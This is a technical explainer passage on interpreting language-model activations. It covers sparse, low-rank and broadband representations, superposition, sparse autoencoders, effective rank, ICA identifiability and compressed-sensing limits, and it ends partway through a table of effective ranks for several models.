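# Interpreting neural networks whose representations are broadband rather than sparse

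## What does it mean for a representation to be sparse, low-rank or broadband?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain a trained neural network by breaking its internal computation into parts a person can understand. The internal state of a network is a long list of numbers, and reading meaning straight off the list almost never works. Most current methods therefore start from a guess about how the numbers are organised: each list is a sum of a few meaningful patterns, drawn from a very large stock of possible ones. Researchers call a representation of that kind sparse. If the guess holds, the job is to find the patterns and name them. If it fails, and each input uses a large share of the available directions at once, the representation is broadband. (That word is a description borrowed from signal engineering. The field has no settled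 term.)

### Activations, directions and bases

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. The vector at one token and one layer is an activation. Attention layers move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token's vector separately. Layers pass information to each other through the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer takes a linear projection of that sum as its input and adds a linear projection of its result back in. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

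The coordinates of a vector depend on the choice of axes, or basis. The point (3, 4) has two non-zero coordinates, but if we rotate the axes so that the first one passes through the point, its coordinates become (5, 0), and only one is non-zero. So the claim that an activation is "spread out" is incomplete unless it specifies the basis.

Some parts of a network do have a special set of axes. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. This function is often ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). On axes rotated by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates (√2, 0) and ReLU leaves it unchanged, so the choice of axes changes the computation. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call such a basis privileged and reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. The residual stream has no privileged basis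 by design. Every layer reads from it and writes to it through a full matrix multiplication, so rotating the whole stream and building the opposite rotation into the matrices would not change the network's behavior.

Training can make some coordinates of a transformer's residual stream stand out somewhat from the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model with a 1,280-dimensional stream and found 20 to 60 coordinates with extreme values at a typical layer. If features pointed in random directions, the entries of an activation should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but fell to almost exactly 3 after they applied a random rotation. They ruled out the normalisation layers as the cause, found strong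 evidence against rounding error, and provisionally attributed the effect to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales each coordinate separately.

A single feature pointing in a random direction puts about 1/√d of its magnitude on each of the d coordinates, or roughly 3% when d is 1,280. An activation containing only one feature can therefore have 1,280 non-zero entries, which matters more for broadband representations than the outliers do.

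### Linear features and superposition

The idea that features are directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French", and the hypothesis is that the activation equals $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$, where $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $W_i$ is its direction. The activation is linear in the strengths, but the strengths can be complicated nonlinear functions of the input. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill et al., 2025) gives an example from an image model, in which the representation of a picture with an elephant and a pink ball is close to the sum of those of an elephant picture and a pink-ball picture.

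People mean different things by the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of hypotheses that differ on which representations count as the same. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. Known counterexamples refute the strong version and hardly anything could refute the weak one, so they propose stating the claim for one feature, at one location, in one model, on one dataset.

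The most useful division for this report comes from *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024). The paper points out that the linear representation hypothesis has historically combined two claims. The first is that each representation lies along a one-dimensional line, and the second is that the model's state is a sparse sum of such representations. A network in which every feature is a direction, but thousands of features are active on every token, would satisfy the first claim and violate the second.

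Sparsity matters so much because of superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. Only d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. Storing features along these directions causes interference, where one active feature makes every feature with an overlapping direction appear slightly active too.

The toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues demonstrates this in about the smallest network that allows it. The input $x$ holds $n$ artificial features, each equal to zero with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ compresses them into $m < n$ dimensions, and its transpose tries to restore them:

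$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Training minimises the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance. With five features and two dimensions, the outcome depends on $S$. When the features are dense (always active), the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three, much as principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions with the most variance. As the features become sparser, the network keeps more of them, at first by putting two on one line, pointing in opposite directions. With five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, the directions form a regular pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network keeps only the $m$ most important features at any sparsity.

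For example, a network can represent two features in one dimension by giving one the direction +1 and the other −1. When only one is active, the readout for the other is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the interference causes no error. When both are fully active, they cancel and the network can recover neither. The training loss averages over these cases, and the chance that any particular set of $k$ features is active is $(1-S)^k S^{n-k}$. As $S$ approaches 1, inputs with two or more active features become too rare to affect the average much.

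In a toy model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, nothing singled out the feature directions once all features were always active, so the network used arbitrary directions instead. With dense inputs of this kind, there may be no fact about which directions are "the" features. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which reports the experiment, warns that it is very unclear how much of the toy model carries over to real networks.

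*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds the number of dimensions needed to store features in superposition. It distinguishes linear representation (the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions) from linear accessibility (a dot product with some probe vector recovers each feature's strength to within a small error). Suppose there are $m$ possible features and at most $k$ are active at once. If any decoding algorithm is allowed, classical results in compressed sensing show that on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions suffice. If decoding must be linear, the paper proves that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions suffice and that about $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$ are necessary. With linear decoding, the required dimension therefore grows only logarithmically with the total number of features,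 but roughly quadratically with the number active at once. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a $d$-dimensional residual stream can support linear decoding of up to about $k = \sqrt{d}$ active features, or 64 when $d = 4{,}096$. This is a worst-case bound over all combinations of features, and a real network might do better on the combinations that actually occur.

### Sparse autoencoders

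If activations are sparse sums, one can try to recover the directions from the activations alone. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write an activation as a constant vector plus a sum of feature strengths times unit directions, with more directions than dimensions. This gives more unknown strengths than equations, so one can solve for the strengths only if nearly all of them are zero.

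The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on a large collection of activations. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}},$$

and training minimises

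$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary, and each entry of $z$ is the strength of one latent. The first term of the loss penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between the two terms. The second term also shrinks the strengths that should be large. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. They trained such an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

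Two numbers summarise the result. L0 is the average count of non-zero entries in $z$. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than always predicting the mean. Neither FVU nor L0 means much without the other, because reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the number of dimensions.

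Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak SAE encoder, built much like an MLP layer, because they worried that a stronger algorithm might extract features that the network itself cannot access. A high FVU therefore has at least two possible explanations: the activations may have no sparse code, or they may have one that a linear map followed by a ReLU cannot find. Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe does not significantly raise the number of features it can access, so the roughly $k^2$ scaling also applies to ordinary SAE encoders.

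### Energy and effective rank

An SAE is trained to represent each activation with a short code. A second family of measurements identifies which directions a whole collection of activations occupies.

The energy of an activation is its squared length. On perpendicular axes, this is the sum of the squared coordinates, and rotating the axes doesn't change it. For example, (3, 4) has energy 9 + 16 = 25. If we rotate the axes so that the first points along this vector, its coordinates become (5, 0), and its energy is 25 + 0 = 25. For a collection of activations, we subtract the mean and compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The average energy of the centered activations along a unit direction $u$ is then $u^\top \Sigma u$. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the principal components, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ are the average energies along them. The eigenvalues sum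 to the total variance, and their ordered list is the covariance spectrum.

Counting the non-zero eigenvalues gives the rank, which is a poor guide in practice because a trace of noise makes every eigenvalue non-zero. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a graded version. Take a matrix with singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, divide each by their sum to get proportions $p_k$, and compute

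$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big).$$

The effective rank is 1 if all the data lie along a single direction, and it equals the ordinary rank if all the non-zero singular values are the same. Rotating or rescaling the data doesn't change it. In their example, a 4×4 matrix with a correlation parameter ρ has rank 4 for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1, but its effective rank is 4 at ρ = 0, about 3.1 at ρ = 0.5 and about 1.5 at ρ = 0.9.

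Published figures can't always be compared directly, because researchers apply the formula to different matrices. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the matrix of mean-centred activations, whose singular values are proportional to standard deviations. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) applies it to the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are variances. *Layer-wise dynamic rank for compressing large language models* (2025) also uses squared singular values, but of weight matrices. For a two-dimensional cloud with standard deviations 3 and 1, the standard-deviation version gives 1.75 and the variance version gives 1.38. The variance version is never higher, because squaring exaggerates the inequality between directions. "Effective rank" without further comment means the standard-deviation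 version. By that measure, Wang and colleagues put the residual stream at around 90% of its full dimension.

### Four kinds of structure

Effective rank counts the directions that a whole dataset uses, not the numbers needed to describe a single activation. Most of the confusion comes from the difference between these two counts. The table gives a small example of each case, with the effective rank that a large, balanced sample would have.

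| Structure | Example vectors | How they arise | Effective rank | Needed per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse in an overcomplete dictionary | (1.93, 0.52), (−0.71, 0.71), (−0.78, −2.90) | A positive multiple of one of three directions, 120° apart | 2 of 2 | One number and a label |
| Dense but low-rank | (3, 1, 2), (0, 4, 2), (−2, −4, −3) | a(1, 1, 1) + b(1, −1, 0), with a and b varying freely | About 2 of 3 | Two numbers |
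| Curved | (1, 0), (0.62, 0.78), (−0.22, 0.97) | Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday on a seven-day circle | 2 of 2 | One angle |
| Broadband | (0.4, −1.1, 0.7), (−1.3, 0.2, 0.9), (0.8, 1.5, −0.6) | Three independent draws from a bell curve | 3 of 3 | Three numbers |

In the sparse case, every coordinate is non-zero, and PCA can't single out any direction because the variance is the same in all of them. An SAE with three latents would still reconstruct the data exactly, with only one latent active per data point (an L0 of 1).

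In the low-rank case, by contrast, PCA finds the structure immediately. The third coordinate is always the average of the first two, so one direction in the space carries no energy. A sparse dictionary helps little because a and b are both non-zero for almost every vector. The activations are dense, but two numbers, a and b, are still enough to describe each one.

Curved structure can also have a short description, though not as a list of independent strengths. Engels and colleagues found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate nearly fixes the other. It still occupies a flat two-dimensional subspace, and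 a sparse sum could include many such features, so curvature and sparsity are compatible. An SAE can also imitate the circle by using one latent for each day. This is tolerable for seven days, but for a continuous quantity, the number of latents grows with the precision one wants.

Unlike all of these, the broadband example can't be improved by any choice of axes, because the cloud looks the same however it is rotated. A Gaussian cloud is reducible by the definition of Engels and colleagues, since it splits into independent one-dimensional parts. But a round cloud splits equally well along every set of perpendicular axes, so the split does not pick out any features. Three numbers per point are easy to work with, but in a model with a 4,096-dimensional stream the same situation would mean thousands of numbers per token, none of them more meaningful than any other mixture.

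People often mistake evidence for sparse structure in superposition for evidence of broadband structure, or the other way round, because the two share many properties. In both, nearly every coordinate is active, individual neurons respond to unrelated things, and the effective rank is close to its maximum. Even their full covariance matrices can be identical. But sparse structure, unlike broadband structure, has a dictionary in which each activation has only a few non-zero entries.

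Requiring only that such a dictionary exists is too weak, because one always does if its size is unlimited. Gao and colleagues note that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct any activation perfectly with one active latent, by having a latent for every direction, but would reveal no structure. A fair count of code length therefore has to include the bits needed to describe the dictionary. For a round cloud in $d$ dimensions, halving the error of a one-latent code multiplies the number of latents by about $2^{d-1}$, which is impractical for any realistic $d$.

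The other qualification is that we call a representation broadband when a search for sparse or low-rank structure has failed, and a better search can overturn that conclusion. Lee and colleagues recount a similar case involving linearity, in a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, which might have suggested a nonlinear representation. But probes trained to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99% on the same model. The board was linearly readable, but the first probes had been trained on the wrong features. A single activation could also combine all three cases, with a sparse sum, a few directions that are always in use, and a broadband remainder.

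## When can sparse structure be recovered from activations that look dense?

Sparse and broadband activations can have identical covariance spectra because covariance averages over tokens, so it doesn't show whether energy is spread across all tokens or concentrated on a few.

### Same spectrum, different codes

A $d$-dimensional activation can be built from $d$ independent copies of a random source with mean 0 and variance 1. The source could be Gaussian, or it could be sparse, equal to zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise to $+1/\sqrt{p}$ or $-1/\sqrt{p}$ with equal probability. The sparse source has variance $p \times (1/\sqrt{p})^2 = 1$ for any $p$. In both cases the activation's covariance matrix is the identity, before and after any rotation, so every eigenvalue is 1 and the effective rank is $d$. No statistic based on the covariance alone can therefore distinguish the two cases,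 even though with $p = 0.01$ and $d = 2{,}304$ an activation has about 23 non-zero sources in the sparse case and 2,304 in the Gaussian case.

The fourth moment (the average of $s^4$) does distinguish them. It is 3 for the Gaussian and $p \times (1/\sqrt{p})^4 = 1/p$ for the other source, which is 100 when $p = 0.01$.

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, infer how redundant a network's code is from how quickly the eigenvalues of its activations decay. In an image autoencoder, they found slower decay in the middle layers than at either end, and concluded that the middle layers use a less redundant code. That seems right about how much of the space the code fills, but a code that fills the space may still be sparse, so slow decay doesn't rule out sparse structure.

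Fourth moments also indicate which direction to look in. If a unit vector $u$ mixes the sparse sources with weights $u_i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,(u \cdot s)^4 = 3 + \Big(\frac{1}{p} - 3\Big)\sum_i u_i^4 .$$

Along a single source, the sum is 1 and the fourth moment is 100. For an equal mix of two sources, the fourth moment is 51.5. For a random direction in 2,304 dimensions, the sum is about 3/2,304 and the fourth moment is 3.13, close to the Gaussian value of 3. A sparse code therefore looks almost Gaussian along nearly every direction, so recovering it requires searching for the exceptions.

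### The rotation argument

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the classical way to search for sparse structure. It models an activation as $x = As$, where $s$ is a vector of independent sources and $A$ is an unknown square matrix. ICA first whitens the activations by rescaling their principal components to variance 1. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explains that only a rotation then remains unknown. ICA picks the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible.

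With Gaussian sources, this can't work. The density of $d$ independent standard Gaussians is proportional to $\exp(-\|s\|^2/2)$, so it depends only on the length of $s$. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ preserves lengths, so $Qs$ has exactly the same distribution as $s$. We can also write

$$x = As = (AQ^\top)(Qs).$$

The same data could come from sources $s$ with the columns of $A$ as feature directions, or from sources $Qs$ with the columns of $AQ^\top$, for any orthogonal $Q$. An unsupervised method receives only the data, so it must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in at least one. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) points out that two Gaussian sources are enough to cause this problem, because they can always be rotated within the plane they span.

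A single Gaussian source doesn't prevent recovery, because the rotational ambiguity arises only between two or more Gaussian sources. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if the sources are independent, none is constant, and at most one is Gaussian, then any linear map that makes its outputs independent recovers the sources, up to their order and scale. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) restates this result.

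Sparsity does not appear among these conditions. The table compares four sources, all with variance 1.

| Source | Share of tokens where it is non-zero | Fourth moment of one source | Fourth moment of an equal mix of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Zero 99% of the time | 1% | 100 | 51.5 |
| Zero two-thirds of the time | 33% | 3 | 3 |
| Always +1 or −1 | 100% | 1 | 2 |

The last source is never zero, but ICA can still recover it because mixing changes its distribution. ICA fails on a dense code only if the code is also Gaussian or close to it. The source in the third row is not Gaussian (its sixth moment is 9 rather than 15), but it has the same fourth moment as a Gaussian, so a search needs a measure other than the fourth moment to find it.

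Every way around the rotation argument needs extra information. *$\sigma$-PCA* (2023) notes that PCA can identify even Gaussian sources if the true directions are perpendicular and the variances all differ. Features in superposition can't all be perpendicular, so this is little help for language models. *Independent mechanism analysis* also lists correlation over time and changes in the distribution as routes to identifiability. The rotation argument applies to methods that treat activations as independent draws from one distribution. It doesn't rule out learning more from token order, labels or the network's weights.

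ICA runs without error on Gaussian data. *How Many Separable Sources?* warns that it will still split a Gaussian subspace into "sources", which then reflect random fluctuations in the sample. We can estimate the size of this effect from a direction that passes through one of $n$ whitened Gaussian activations in $d$ dimensions. That activation has a projection of about $\sqrt{d}$, so it alone adds about $d^2/n$ to the fourth moment. With a million tokens and 2,304 dimensions, this is 5.3, so a search can find directions in pure noise with an excess kurtosis (the fourth moment at unit variance, minus 3) of about 5.

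### How many features can be active at once?

ICA as described finds at most $d$ sources, but in superposition there are more features than dimensions. Compressed sensing can handle this case if the dictionary of feature directions is known. Suppose the activation is $x = Az$, where the dictionary $A$ holds $m > d$ feature directions in $d$ dimensions and $z$ holds the feature strengths, $k$ of which are non-zero. Many values of $z$ reproduce $x$ exactly. The usual method, $\ell_1$ minimisation, picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute strengths.

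Chandrasekaran, Recht and colleagues (2010), in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems*, proved that for random Gaussian directions this recovers the true code with high probability if $d$ is above roughly

$$2k \ln\frac{m}{k} + \frac{5k}{4}.$$

The residual stream in Google's Gemma 2 2B has width $d = 2{,}304$. With a dictionary of a million features and $k = 120$, the first term is $2 \times 120 \times 9.03 = 2{,}167$ and the second is 150. The total is 2,317, slightly more than $d$, so the guarantee covers at most 119 active features, or about 5% of the number of dimensions. The size of the dictionary matters much less than the number of active features. With 100,000 features in the dictionary the limit is 163, and with 10 million it is 94.

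Recovery fails abruptly beyond the limit. *Living on the edge* (Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues, 2013) explains why problems of this kind have a sharp threshold. In its simulations, $\ell_1$ minimisation goes from almost always succeeding to almost always failing as the number of measurements drops. The formula above is only a sufficient condition, so the actual threshold is higher. For the same $d$ and $m$, a numerical estimate is around 190 active features.

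Past the threshold, $\ell_1$ minimisation returns the wrong features, because a code other than the true one reproduces the activation exactly with a smaller sum of strengths. The reconstruction error is still zero, so it can't be used to detect the mistake.

The true code can remain unique well beyond that point. If two codes with $k$ active features gave the same activation, their difference would be a code with at most $2k$ active features that maps to zero. With random directions in 2,304 dimensions, any 2,304 of them are linearly independent, so this can't happen for $k$ up to 1,152. Between about 190 and 1,152 active features, the true code is the sparsest one, but $\ell_1$ minimisation usually fails to find it. Klindt and colleagues note that sparse inference is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in general. By $k = 2{,}304$, sparsity can no longer identify the true code,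 because any 2,304 of the directions can reproduce any activation.

A dense remainder makes recovery harder. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also treat the case where the activation is a sparse sum plus noise of bounded length. Keeping the error in the recovered code to at most four times the length of the noise requires roughly four times as many dimensions as recovery without noise. In the Gemma-sized example, the guarantee falls from 119 active features to 25. I think 25 is the more relevant figure for language models if their activations combine a sparse part with a broadband part.

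Learned dictionaries may behave better or worse than random ones. A network could raise the limit by giving nearly perpendicular directions to features that often occur together, or lower it by giving similar directions to related features. Compressed sensing also assumes that the dictionary is known, which Klindt and colleagues call unrealistic, whereas researchers studying a real network have to learn it from the activations. And an SAE doesn't run $\ell_1$ minimisation on each activation. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that its simple encoder falls short of optimal recovery, and evidence that a more expressive encoder recovers more. So 120 is a rough scale for Gemma 2 2B, not a count of the features the model uses or a ceiling on what an SAE could find.

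### Reading features with a dot product

A network doesn't run $\ell_1$ minimisation between layers either. If the next layer has to pick out each feature with a dot product, the proofs behind the bounds of Garg and colleagues can be used to quantify how limiting this is.

The upper bound uses unit directions whose overlaps are all below some $\mu$. Each of the $k$ active features then changes the reading of any other feature by less than $\mu$, so the total error is below $k\mu$. Random directions with entries $\pm 1/\sqrt{d}$ achieve $\mu \approx \sqrt{4 \ln m / d}$, which is 0.155 for a million features in 2,304 dimensions. Telling "on" (1) from "off" (0) requires an error below 0.5, so this construction guarantees correct readings only when at most three features are active.

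That is a worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. Typically the signs vary and the error is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 120 active features, this is 0.23. A threshold of 0.5 is then 2.2 standard deviations from zero, and about 1.4% of inactive features cross it. If there are a million features, that gives 14,000 false positives against 120 active features. With 25 active features, the error is 0.10 and the expected number of false positives is about one.

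This gives some reason for optimism. If a network needs to read its features cleanly through dot products, it has to keep the number of active features well within the range where $\ell_1$ minimisation works. But it may not need to read every feature cleanly, and a layer that uses a few hundred features and tolerates noise in those has much less need to limit how many are active.

The lower bound holds for any choice of directions. The dot products between all $m$ probes and all $m$ feature directions form a matrix. Accurate reading requires this matrix to be close to the identity, but its rank is at most $d$. A known result on such matrices implies that some off-diagonal entries must be large. Garg and colleagues apply this result to every sufficiently large subset of features, then use a theorem about graphs to show that some probe must overlap substantially with at least $2k$ other features.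 At least $k$ of those overlaps have the same sign, and activating those $k$ features together makes the probe's reading inaccurate.

They also show that the direction that represents a feature can differ from the probe that reads it. Suppose the vectors $c_i$, $a$ and $b$ are all nearly perpendicular to one another, and feature $i$ has direction $c_i + \lambda a$ and probe $c_i + \lambda b$. The shared parts barely affect the readings. But with $\lambda = 3$, any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and if the features are independent, about 90% of the variance lies along $a$. Judged by the spectrum, the activations would look almost one-dimensional, although every feature remains readable.

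### When does training produce a recoverable code?

The results so far take the code as given, while *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) asks when training would produce a recoverable one. In its model, hidden variables (latents) generate the inputs through an unknown invertible function, and a network learns to classify them. The class probabilities are given by a linear map of the latents followed by a softmax. If the network has at least as many dimensions as the rank of that map, the part of its representation that affects the output is a linear function of the latents at the optimum. With fewer dimensions, the best encoder is generically nonlinear. In a test with rank 8, nonlinear encoders beat linear ones whenever the network had fewer than eight dimensions, and the gap vanished at eight or more.

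A linear function of the latents can still mix them arbitrarily, which is the same rotation problem. Zhou and Klindt prove two theorems that remove this problem.

The first theorem covers networks with exactly as many neurons as latents. If the latents and the activations are both non-negative, each neuron has a fixed variance, and training favors small activations, then each neuron encodes exactly one latent. For example, an exponentially distributed latent with mean 1 has variance 1 and average energy 2. An equal mix of two such latents, scaled to variance 1, has mean $\sqrt{2}$ and average energy 3. Mixing raises the energy, so the optimal neurons don't mix latents. This result doesn't require that only a few latents be active, since an exponential variable is almost never exactly zero.

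The second theorem covers the case where there are more latents than dimensions. Suppose at most $k$ latents are active at once, and the labels depend on them through a compressing matrix that never maps a code with between 1 and $2k$ non-zero entries to zero. Then the trained network inherits this property, and each activation has a unique $k$-sparse code. This is the same uniqueness condition as in the previous example with 1,152 active features, so it guarantees that the code exists but not that anyone can find it.

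In their simulations, sparse inference recovered the true latents almost perfectly at every sparsity level they tried when they supplied those latents for fitting the decoder. When the method had to learn the dictionary itself, the average correlation with the true latents was about 0.86 with one active latent per input, and fell notably as more became active.

Neither theorem transfers directly to language models. Both assume that training reaches a global optimum and that a true set of latents exists, and Zhou and Klindt call the second assumption the largest gap in their theory. In their ablations, the axis-aligned result held under moderate violations of several other assumptions but degraded substantially when the latents could be negative.

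### Non-Gaussian directions in three language models

The best evidence so far on whether real activations are Gaussian comes from *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026). Liu and Han ran ICA on a million activations at each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. They first scaled every activation to unit length, which reduces the influence of a few tokens with enormous activations.

In all three models, random directions had an excess kurtosis close to zero. The decoder directions of public SAEs had higher values, and ICA directions had the highest. SAE training doesn't reward kurtosis, so the SAE result is a partly independent sign that the activations have non-Gaussian structure. ICA does search for non-Gaussian directions, so random directions are not a fair control for it. But the four example components that Liu and Han test in detail have excess kurtosis between 23 and 298.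 By the earlier estimate, a search through Gaussian noise would reach about 0.6 in GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, and about 5 in Gemma. The activations are therefore not a round Gaussian cloud, and the rotation argument doesn't fully apply to them.

Many of the directions also seem interpretable. Annotators inspected 150 randomly chosen components, labeled 142 and were highly confident in 127 of the labels. A second expert then tested each of those 127 labels with new prompts that should or should not activate the component, and judged 121 supported and six partly supported. For example, one GPT-2 component responds to video game language but scores near zero on sentences with the same structure about dinner parties or office work.

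None of this shows that the activations are sparse, because kurtosis depends mostly on rare extreme values, so a component can have a heavy tail while most of its energy is dense. Suppose a component follows a standard Gaussian on 99.9% of tokens and a Gaussian with ten times the standard deviation on the remaining 0.1%. Its excess kurtosis is about 24, similar to the lowest of the four examples, but 91% of its variance comes from the ordinary tokens. A source that is exactly zero on 96% of tokens has about the same kurtosis. The labels can't distinguish these cases because annotators relied mainly on a component's highest-scoring examples. Whitening also gives every direction the same variance, so a list of ICA components doesn't show how much of the original energy each one carries.

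Three other results suggest that the search is incomplete:

- The fit didn't always settle. In GPT-2 Small, eight of the 12 layers met the strict convergence test, and ten did when Liu and Han required only 95% of components to be stable. For difficult layers they reduced the number of components. A Gaussian subspace would cause this kind of instability, but so would slow optimisation.
- Components that need more preceding text to activate tend to have lower kurtosis, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Searching for non-Gaussian directions therefore favors features tied to particular words and short phrases over features of the wider context.
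- ICA and SAEs only partly agree. Most ICA components have a moderately similar SAE direction, but in the examples that Liu and Han list, the best cosine similarity ranges from 0.08 to 0.75.

ICA also returns at most $d$ components, so it can't produce the large dictionary that superposition implies. Liu and Han present it as a first look that takes little compute and helps decide where an SAE is worth training.

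### What a failed search can show

If ICA finds nothing in a layer, that rules out a set of up to $d$ independent, strongly non-Gaussian directions, but it is little evidence against superposition. In the example with a million features in 2,304 dimensions and about 120 active per token, assume that all features are equally strong and equally common. Along the exact direction of one feature, that feature contributes a variance of 1 and the overlaps with all the others contribute 434. The excess kurtosis is about 0.07. With a million tokens, a search can find an excess kurtosis of 5.3 from noise alone, so ICA would have no chance of finding the feature. It would take over 70 million tokens for the noise to fall to 0.07. Yet for someone who has the dictionary, this code is right around the limit where $\ell_1$ minimisation is guaranteed to work.

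An SAE can also fail for several reasons. The encoder may be too weak, the dictionary may be too small, too many features may be active, or a dense remainder may swamp a real sparse part. Even a sparse code that reconstructs activations well may use the wrong features.

Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if a sum of independent variables is exactly Gaussian, then every term in the sum is Gaussian. So activations that were exactly Gaussian in every direction could not be sums of independent sparse features. In practice, the theorem cannot rule out sparse features, because no finite sample can establish exact Gaussianity and the features of real text are not independent.

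A more practical approach is to test what the method can detect by adding artificial sparse features to real activations, varying their strength and how many are active at once, and checking which ones it recovers. If the method reliably finds planted features of a given strength and density but no natural ones, then natural features of that kind are probably absent. If it also misses the planted ones, its failure to find natural ones is only weak evidence that the network lacks them.

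## How is energy spread across directions in real language models?

A covariance spectrum gives the share of energy along each direction, though it can't tell us whether a code is sparse. Wang and colleagues find that the residual stream of language models uses about 90% of its dimensions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, find that a single direction carries between 70% and 99.9% of the stream's variance. These results are compatible because the measurements include different tokens and weight the directions differently.

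### Effective rank at three sites

Wang and colleagues collected 10 million activations at each of three sites: the attention output (what an attention layer adds to the residual stream), the MLP output, and the residual stream at the end of the layer. In most of the models they tried, the effective rank is around 60% of the full dimension for attention outputs and around 90% for the other two. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, the effective rank is about 2,500 for the attention output and 3,611 for the stream. Five repeats on different tokens gave attention-output values within a fraction of a percent of each other, so sampling noise is negligible.

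They also measured how the model's loss changed when they projected an activation onto its top $n$ singular directions, and compared the increase with that from setting the activation to zero. Eliminating 99% of the increase from zeroing took 39.1% of the dimensions for the attention output, 95.3% for the MLP output and 96.9% for the residual stream. The attention figure is much lower even though the 99% standard is probably stricter for attention in absolute terms, since zeroing one attention layer usually raises the loss far less than zeroing the whole stream.

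The low rank of attention outputs comes largely from the output matrix, which multiplies the concatenated outputs of the layer's heads. The variance along any output direction is the product of how much the heads vary along the matching input direction and how strongly the matrix scales that direction. Wang and colleagues found that the matrix's scaling causes most of the drop at the low-energy end of the spectrum. Their intuition is that the heads' subspaces together have just enough dimensions to fill the residual stream, so any overlap leaves some directions unused.

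Training an SAE at a low-rank site produces many dead latents, which never activate. In SAEs with 32,768 latents and 32 active per token, 80% of latents were dead at the attention output of that Llama layer, compared with 46% at the residual stream. Wang and colleagues cut the share of dead latents in a million-latent attention SAE from 87% to below 1% by starting the latents inside the high-energy subspace and using an optimiser that updates only active latents. They did not establish exactly how low rank causes dead latents.

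The 90% figure for the residual stream has exceptions. The table shows the reported effective ranks for the middle layers of other models, converted to shares of the full dimension.

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English | 67% | 92% | 85% |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English | 57% | 77% | 86% |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English | 65% | 88% | 91% |
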